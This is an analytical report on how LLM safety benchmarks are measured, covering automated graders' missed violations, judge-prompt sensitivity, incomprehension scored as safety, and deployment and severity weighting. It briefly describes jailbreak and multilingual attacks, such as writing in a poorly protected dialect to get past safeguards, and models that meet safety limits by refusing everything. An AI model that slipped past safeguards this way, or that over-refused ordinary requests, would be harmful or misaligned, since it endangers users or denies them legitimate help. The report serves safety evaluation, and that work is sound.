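These percentages may overstate the errors in the violation rates, because they also include disagreements about whether a response was a refusal. The overall disagreement in French was 8.3%, but the grader and the annotator agreed on whether a response was acceptable 97% of the time. They disagreed more often about refusals.

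In Japanese, the grader's errors greatly changed the violation rates. The Japanese team published the full results for 400 prompts from AILuminate.

| | Unacceptable, according to people | Unacceptable, according to the grader | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20.3%) | 41 (10.3%) | 51% |
| Model 2 | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) | 37% |

The grader missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses. It also understated the gap between the models, at 7.5 percentage points instead of about 13. It raised no false alarms, but this may be partly because the annotators could see the model's name and the grader's labels while grading. The labels could have made them more likely to agree with the grader.

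The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The grader accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

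Some of the grader's mistakes were simpler. In a French test, a model that was supposed to protect the password "Delta012" said that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012." The grader recorded the attack as a failure even though the reply contained the password.

A grader can agree with people most of the time and still be bad at recognizing unsafe responses. GPT-5.2 matched human labels 93% to 97% of the time in the MultiJail study by Zhang and colleagues, but only 78% of the time in ArabicDialectSafety. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people check GPT-5.2's labels on 700 responses from seven countries and found 82.9% agreement. Part of this variation may come from the mix of safe and unsafe responses in each sample. If people label 95% of a sample safe, a grader that labels everything safe will agree with them 95% of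 the time but miss every unsafe response.

Human labels contain errors too. The Korean team's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their own labels when they looked at a response again. The team recommends a scale with several levels instead of a choice between acceptable and unacceptable.

### How the grader can change the ranking

SalamahBench shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Abdelnasser and colleagues took 1,440 responses from their three Arabic-centered models, 20 from each combination of harm category and variety of Arabic. Two experts labeled every response as safe or unsafe. They agreed on 86%, and a third expert settled the rest. In the final labels, 610 responses were unsafe.

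The table compares the graders' performance on this sample with the violation rates they gave on the whole benchmark.

| Grader | Correct labels | Unsafe responses caught | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Majority of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

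PolyGuard missed more than 93% of the unsafe responses and reversed the models' safety ranking, making Karnak look the safest. Its accuracy was 59.0%, only slightly above the 57.6% it would have scored by labeling every response safe. Combining the graders didn't help much, because the two weaker ones could outvote Qwen3Guard.

A grader can also create false gaps between harm categories when its recall differs between them. Llama Guard 4 flagged 42% of the unsafe responses on intellectual property but only 5% of those on hate. If a model failed equally often in both categories, Llama Guard would flag almost nine times as many violations for intellectual property as for hate.

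Qwen3Guard's recall was more even, between 81% and 100% in every category, but its false alarms were unevenly spread. The published figures imply that 35 of its 36 flags for defamation were correct, but only 29 of its 60 flags for child sexual exploitation were. SalamahBench's rates for child sexual exploitation are therefore probably too high.

Qwen3Guard's recall of 89% may be too high, because the researchers drew about half of the sample from responses that at least one grader had flagged, and such responses are much rarer in the full benchmark. The sample therefore underrepresents unsafe responses that every grader missed. If no grader flagged any of the 67 unsafe responses that Qwen3Guard missed, its recall on the full benchmark could be as low as about 50%.

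These errors are too small to explain the largest gap in SalamahBench, where Qwen 3.8's violation rate on intellectual property rose from 3.0% in Modern Standard Arabic to 33.1% in the worst dialect. Missed violations alone could create that gap only if Qwen3Guard's recall in Modern Standard Arabic were below 10%. False alarms are also unlikely to explain it, because 57 of Qwen3Guard's 60 flags in this category were correct. The check didn't include responses from Qwen 3.8, but a real difference is much more likely than a grading error of that size.

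Even with a single grader, the wording of its instructions can change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions differed in whether they told the grader to assess each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

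DeepSeek V3's violation rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Rewording the instructions without changing the approach changed its rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every set of instructions, but the ranking of models with closer results changed. GLM-5 had a slightly lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one set (15.0% against 16.8%) and a clearly higher rate under another (26.6% against 19.4%).

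The effect was concentrated in one harm category.

| Harm category | Requests | Change in violation rate across the 12 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0 points |

Copyright requests make up a quarter of the set, so a change of 39.6 points in that category can move the overall rate by about 10 points. The change is probably this large because people also disagree about when a paraphrase or partial quotation is harmful. The harassment result is less informative because the grader found no harmful responses in that category under any instructions.

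Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions are best, but it does show that a high copyright rate means little without the grader's instructions. Comparing languages or dialects under the same instructions is safer than relying on the rate itself, because strict or lenient wording affects all the rates being compared.

### Incomprehension counted as safety

Accurate labels can still be misleading if "safe" includes responses that make no sense. In the joint test, a French prompt contained a forbidden question written in a simple code. The model offered to decode it but got the question wrong, so the attack failed and the response was acceptable. The Telugu annotator marked many responses harmless because they were unrelated to the prompt.

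Problems with names may also have made other languages look better on privacy. Some of the privacy prompts came from a Japanese dataset and asked about people with Japanese names. One model garbled the names of a student and a school in a Telugu prompt, then refused to answer on the grounds that it had no access to private information. Such a refusal is weak evidence of what the model would do if it understood the question.

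Weak models seem to have this problem most. Zhang and colleagues found that removing misunderstood prompts changed Grok's violation rates in MultiJail by less than 1 percentage point. *AfriGuard* found many more comprehension failures in ten African languages. It describes "incidental non-assistance," in which a model fails to give harmful help only because its answer is incomplete, garbled or off topic.

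To separate this from a proper refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol scored responses for both safety and language quality. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the ten models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
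| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety score measures how well a model handles both harmful and harmless requests, so garbled answers lower it. Llama 3.1 could rank much better on a count of harmful answers, because unreadable answers rarely help anyone commit a crime.

Choi and colleagues report irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. They wrote 450 adversarial prompts for each of ten countries, in that country's main language. One prompt is about a fraud based on South Korea's system of large housing deposits. They gave the prompts to ten widely used models and 27 models developed for particular countries.

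CroissantLLM, a small French model, had a violation rate of 8.0%, compared with GPT-5.4's 52.9% on the French prompts. But CroissantLLM scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge, and the researchers had to exclude 22% of its responses, mostly because the prompts were too long for it, so its low violation rate is poor evidence that it recognizes harmful requests.

Among the 27 local models, those with lower violation rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). Some of this correlation is automatic because each response gets only one label, so a model that produces more nonsense has fewer responses left that could be labelled unsafe. Results for seven local models with violation rates below 35% show more directly that low rates can reflect incomprehension, since four of them gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals.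 The widely used models almost never gave such replies, so their violation rates need little correction for incomprehension.

### Comparing rates from different tests

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on which harmful requests the test represents, what an attacker is allowed to do and what counts as success. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately.

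They compare this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for at least two years and 40% of patients on an old drug survive for at least three. The new drug may be no better, because more patients survive for two years than for three on any treatment. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison.

Safety tests often differ in a similar way in how many attempts they allow. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an unsafe response, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

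1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Two tests could therefore produce failure rates of 5% and 40% for the same model and prompts. The 79% failure rate for GPT-4 in 2023 has this problem because it combined attempts in several languages.

The choice of prompts can also favor some models. Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer OpenAI and Google models may share these models' weaknesses, which could exaggerate their violation rates relative to other developers' models. Selection can't explain all the differences, since Mistral Large 3, from another developer, had the highest average violation rate of the ten widely used models (98.8%).

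The argument also applies to subsets of prompts within one test. Grok 4.20's violation rate in XL-SafetyBench was 3.1% on the American prompts and 48.2% on the Spanish ones, but the two sets contain different requests, so language may not explain the gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't rule out all comparisons of success rates. Most of their objections to comparing languages no longer apply if the prompts are paired and every language gets the same number of attempts and the same definition of harm. The main remaining risk is that the grader is more accurate in one language than in another.

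### What a trustworthy breakdown needs

Testers need human labels in every group they want to compare, because a grader's average accuracy can hide poor performance in one language, just as a model's average safety score can. They also need to label responses that the grader passed. Checking only the flagged responses would reveal the grader's false alarms but none of the violations it missed.

Suppose a grader flags 500 of 10,000 responses in one language, for a measured violation rate of 5%. People then label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, with each set chosen at random.

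| | Responses | Unsafe in the sample of 200 | Estimated unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 160 (80%) | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 4 (2%) | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 590 |

The corrected violation rate is 5.9%, and the grader's estimated recall is 400 ÷ 590, or 68%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the four unsafe responses that the grader missed. The true share of unsafe responses among those not flagged could be from about 0.8% to 5%, which puts the overall violation rate between roughly 4.7% and 8.8%. Labeling more unflagged responses would narrow that range.

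Some bilingual annotators should grade responses in both of their languages, so that differences between annotators aren't mistaken for differences between languages. They shouldn't see the automatic grader's label or the model's name. A separate label for irrelevant and incoherent replies would keep a model's failure to understand a prompt from being counted as safety. Testers should also publish the automatic grader's exact instructions and, especially for copyright, the range of results under several reasonable wordings of those instructions.

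A table with twelve harm categories and ten languages has 120 cells, so labeling 400 responses in each would require 48,000 human labels. Testers may have to concentrate on the cells that could change a decision and mark the others as unchecked.

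## Weighting failure rates by real use and severity

Choosing how many prompts of each kind to include in a benchmark also sets how much each kind counts toward the average score. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a safety test with 100 conversations in each harm category, about half of which include attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Beam failed to refuse or redirect 11.1% of the harmful requests, but only 5.3% of the clearly harmful ones. The rest were ambiguous requests for harmful content. If the two kinds were equally common, Beam failed on about 17% of the ambiguous requests. The same model's failure rate would then have been about 16% on a test with nine ambiguous requests for every clear one.

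### Three alternatives to counting prompts

Testers can weight every stratum equally, as in the category-balanced average, or use deployment weights, which reflect real use. Severity weights, a third option, count a violation for more when it could do more damage. Combining deployment and severity weights gives the expected harm:

expected harm = c₁p₁s₁ + c₂p₂s₂ + c₃p₃s₃ + …

Here cₖ is the prevalence of stratum k, the share of all messages that are harmful requests of that kind. As before, pₖ is the violation rate, and sₖ is the severity of a typical violation. The next table uses the violation rates from the earlier three-category example, with invented figures for prevalence and severity.

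| Harm category | Requests per million messages | Violation rate | Unsafe responses | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 200 | 1% | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Hate | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Privacy | 500 | 30% | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Total | 1,700 | | 172 | | 600 |

Violent crimes account for about 1% of the unsafe responses but a third of the total expected harm. If their severity were 200 instead of 100, they would contribute more expected harm than privacy does.

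Few benchmarks provide the severity levels needed for this weighting. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks, most of which rely on pass-or-fail rates, and found that 36 distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those 36 justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others use their creators' own judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

### Claude 3 Haiku's refusals, weighted by real conversations

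Yu and colleagues show what prevalence can do to a set of similar-looking scores. They took refusal rates on harmful prompts from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and calculated

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The prevalence figures come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). *WildChat* gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million of them between April 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI's moderation tool sorted the harmful content into categories. The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024.

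| Harm category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Non-refusals per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,504 |

The failure rate for sexual content is about nine times the rate for self-harm, but its calibrated frequency is about 1,000 times as high, mostly because sexual content is more common in real use.

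These figures follow the appendix to Yu and colleagues' paper because the table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and calibrated frequencies of its last two categories, violence and sexual content. The table gives violence a refusal rate of 80.6%, a prevalence of 0.79% and a calibrated frequency of 1.15%, but that refusal rate would give a frequency of only 0.15% (19.4% of 0.79%). The 1.15% belongs to sexual content, whose prevalence is 5.93%. The paper's general point still holds, but a reader of the main text would wrongly conclude that violence is the most frequent problem.

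The calibration preserves the ranking of models within one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. It does not preserve the ranking when the categories are combined, although Yu and colleagues write that it does. With equal weights on the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of the prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. With WildChat's weights, Opus has about 20,000 non-refusals per million messages and Llama about 13,700, because sexual content makes up 86% of the combined prevalence and Llama refused more of it.

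The formula also treats every non-refusal as a failure, although many are safe. And it assumes that models respond to real messages as they do to the benchmark's prompts. Much of the sexual content in WildChat may be ordinary erotic fiction, while the benchmark uses specially written prompts that break a policy. Yu and colleagues rightly present the result as an illustration of scale, not a precise estimate of risk.

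Benchmarks could instead include prompts in proportion to their real prevalence. That would make the pooled average easier to interpret but the results for rare categories less reliable. In a test with 12,000 prompts in these four categories, about 10,300 would concern sexual content and only 87 would concern self-harm. Testers can avoid this problem by writing enough prompts for every category and weighting the results afterward.

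### Current data on real use

WildChat's mix of languages differs from ChatGPT's. English accounts for 53% of WildChat messages, Chinese for 13%, Russian for 12% and Spanish for under 3%. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Deployment weights from WildChat would therefore give Russian more than four times the weight of Spanish, which would be badly wrong for ChatGPT. OpenAI also lists Arabic as a single language, so its figures can't be used to weight Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic separately.

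OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the most common message topics are practical guidance, writing and seeking information. Creating and analyzing images and other media has grown to 7.8% of messages. Because these topics don't correspond to harm categories, the figures don't show how often people make each kind of harmful request. A request for practical guidance could be about a recipe or a poison. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex. A company that uses the model in its own product would need its own figures.

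Prevalence estimates for harmful content depend heavily on who collected the conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT. Zhao and colleagues warn that the anonymous service they used to collect WildChat may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. Estimates also vary by product. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, the average toxicity score was 4.6 times as high for Claude as for Perplexity.

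The detection method adds more uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, Detoxify, on the WildChat messages. At least one of the two tools flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. They checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so either tool alone would miss many cases.

### From a small share to a number of people

Developers can estimate prevalence in their own products. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. As Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reported, ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users:

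800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so if the share has stayed the same, the number has risen to 1.8 million. The true number of people may be lower because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out, one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

Weights based on users can differ from weights based on messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that only 0.01% of messages do. Weighting by messages would therefore give this group one seventh of the weight it would get by counting users. Message weights are better for estimating how many unsafe responses a model produces, while user weights are better for estimating how many people it might harm.

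Small detection errors can also distort such low rates. Suppose 500 of every million messages show signs of suicidal thinking. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the other messages will flag 450 real cases and about 500 false ones. The measured prevalence will be 0.095%, nearly twice the true 0.05%. OpenAI describes this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

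Even with a perfect prevalence estimate, estimating failures in real use requires a violation rate that applies to ordinary conversations. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updated GPT-5 responded as desired 91% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 9% by a prevalence of 0.05% gives 45 poor responses per million messages. This estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to cause failures and warns that the error rates don't represent normal use.

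A newer method avoids this multiplication. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, has an unreleased model write new responses and counts the problems. The mix of requests in those conversations supplies the deployment weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before they saw the results from real use. Across four releases, the method's estimates were better than those from conversations chosen as likely to cause trouble.

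But this method is weak for rare, severe harms. If a failure occurs once in two million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million will contain no examples of it about half the time. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which OpenAI recommends targeted tests for such risks and simulated deployment for risks likely to appear in normal traffic.

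### Total harm and the risk to one user

Deployment weights measure how much harm a model does in total, not how safe it is for each person who uses it. A worked example from Yu and colleagues shows the difference. They tested chatbots on mental health scenarios involving American teenagers and weighted the results by each product's reach and by how common and how severe each problem is. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5.

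GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the relevant teenagers and Claude 3%, a ratio of about 20. GPT-5.6 Sol's total burden was 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, so its burden per conversation was about 30% lower (14 ÷ 20 = 0.7). The total is more useful to a health agency deciding which company to contact first, while the figure per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

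The same confusion can leave a small group unprotected. Suppose 0.5% of harmful requests are in a dialect where the model's violation rate is 20%, and the rate for all other requests is 0.5%. The deployment-weighted average is

(0.005 × 20%) + (0.995 × 0.5%) = 0.1% + 0.4975% ≈ 0.6%

A buyer would see an average only 0.1 percentage points above the majority's rate, even though a harmful request in the dialect is 40 times as likely to get an unsafe response. For a product with 1.2 billion users, 0.5% of users would be six million people.

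These weights also affect what a developer chooses to fix. Cutting the dialect's rate from 20% to 0.5% would lower the average by about 0.1 percentage points, and so would cutting the majority's rate from 0.5% to 0.4%. A developer that cares only about the average would choose whichever takes less work, and might never fix the failures in the dialect.

That choice can be rational, because if each unsafe response does the same damage, both improvements prevent the same amount of harm. The case for fixing the dialect first rests on fairness, or on the view that no user should face a much higher risk than others, and no weighted average captures either idea.

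### Problems with weights from past use

Conversation logs record how people used a particular product with its existing safeguards. If a chatbot works badly in an Arabic dialect, speakers of that dialect may switch to Modern Standard Arabic or stop using the chatbot, so the dialect gets a small weight partly because the product serves it poorly. Refusals can distort the counts in either direction, since some users give up while others reword the same request several times. Model updates also change the logs. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic responses in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to an OpenAI update.

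The mix of users and topics also changes. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT's users between July 2023 and June 2026. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Weights need regular updates because a model that looks safe under last year's weights may be less safe for people who have joined since.

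Attackers are a harder problem because they can choose the stratum where a model is weakest. In the dialect example, someone who wants harmful help can use a translation tool to write in the dialect, where safeguards fail 20% of the time. If the outcome of each attempt is independent, three attempts have a 49% chance of producing at least one unsafe response. The 0.6% average describes the risk from people who write as they normally would.

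WildChat contains evidence consistent with the idea that attackers return to what works. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven widely shared jailbreak prompts, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The prompts appeared 9,845 times but came from at most 1,297 of roughly 205,000 users. Their success rates ranged from 16% to 71%. The average user of each of the two least successful prompts sent it four or five times, compared with about 6 to 19 times for the others. Part of the difference may come from what the prompts were for.

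Generating several responses to each request also reveals failures that a single response can miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. With one response per request, four of the models produced harmful content for fewer than 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers generated more responses to the same requests, every model produced harmful content for more of them, and the safety ranking sometimes changed. Neither deployment weights nor equal weights can correct for this, because the violation rates they are applied to already leave out these failures.

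### Severity scales as value judgments

No measurement can establish how many privacy violations are as bad as one response that helps somebody plan a murder. For their mental health test, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert a clinical scale from 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten cases at level 1 therefore count as much as one at level 3. If the weights rose in equal steps, it would take only three. Both sets of weights keep the levels in the same order, but they could lead a developer to work on different problems.

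People also disagree about how bad the same response is. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated chatbot responses as less toxic than women did, and ratings also differed by political views and race. Using the majority's label would hide the judgment of a smaller group, which might be the group the response harms. Clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

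Money might seem to offer a neutral scale, but it brings its own difficulties. Yu and colleagues estimated the annual copyright liability of a company whose chatbot gets 3.65 million queries a year:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of queries that are copyright jailbreaks | 1% |
| Violation rate for GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6% |
| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

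Multiplying these by the number of queries gives about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000. No figure exists for copyright alone, so the first factor is the share of all jailbreaks in WildChat, many of which ask for erotica.

The damages matter even more. The American court awards that the researchers used ordinarily range from $345 to $2.9 million, which puts the annual liability between about $150 and $1.3 million. The expected loss depends on the mean award, which a few huge awards raise above the typical one. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the researchers assumed for their range, the mean is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected annual liability would be nearly $180,000. Similarly, when a few violations could cause catastrophic physical harm, the severity of a typical violation is a poor guide to the average.

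Some safety researchers reject such calculations. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI systems fail because of complex interactions between people and technology, so multiplying probabilities can give false reassurance. They reply that nuclear power and aviation are just as complex, and that engineers in those fields use rough estimates to find the largest risks, then add safety margins. This is a good defense of using expected harm to set priorities, but a weaker defense of using it to declare a product safe, because the sum leaves out any kind of failure that was overlooked.

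### Several averages and a limit for each group

Testers can use more than one set of weights. Suppose the dialect in the earlier example is one of ten varieties of a language, and the other nine each have a violation rate of 0.5%.

| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-weighted average | 0.6% | How often harmful requests get unsafe responses overall |
| Equally weighted average | 2.45% | How the model does in a typical variety, regardless of its number of speakers |
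| Highest rate in any variety | 20% | The risk for the worst-served users, and for attackers who find the weakness |

Publishing all three would alert a buyer that something is wrong. The weights and rates should also have ranges. If the dialect makes up between 0.5% and 2% of requests, and a test of 200 prompts puts its violation rate between 15% and 26%, the deployment-weighted average is between about 0.6% and 1.0%. The average is low throughout that range even though the dialect's rate is unacceptably high.

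A separate limit for each stratum offers more direct protection. A developer could decide in advance not to release a model in any language or dialect where its violation rate exceeds 2%. This rule doesn't depend on estimates of how many people use each dialect, so outdated logs can't weaken it. It also prevents good results in one group from making up for bad results in another, which AILuminate's overall grade allows. Developers can set stricter limits for more severe harms without calculating exactly how much worse one harm is than another. For instance, the limit could be 5% for unqualified financial advice and 0.1% for help with weapons.

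The rule has to allow for chance. With 800 prompts in a stratum, a developer could allow at most nine unsafe responses. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 99% of the time. But with 40 strata, a model with a true rate of 0.5% in all of them would have more than a 25% chance of failing at least one. The developer could retest any failing stratum with new prompts, provided there are again enough of them to catch a real problem.

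Even if a model gives no unsafe responses, testers need about 3,000 prompts to be reasonably confident that its true rate of unsafe responses is below 0.1%. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts in each harm category, which can support a limit of about 0.3% at best. For the gravest harms, testers may therefore need experts to attack the model and additional safeguards, as well as a measured rate.

A model could meet a dialect's violation limit by refusing everything written in that dialect, so each stratum also needs a limit on over-refusal. A strict limit can also increase harm. If a new model halves the violation rate in every dialect but still exceeds the limit in one, blocking its release leaves everyone with the more dangerous old model. The developer could instead release the new model with a filter for that dialect or a deadline for meeting the limit. Either way, the developer should publish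 that dialect's violation rate separately, so that its speakers can see the risk they face.
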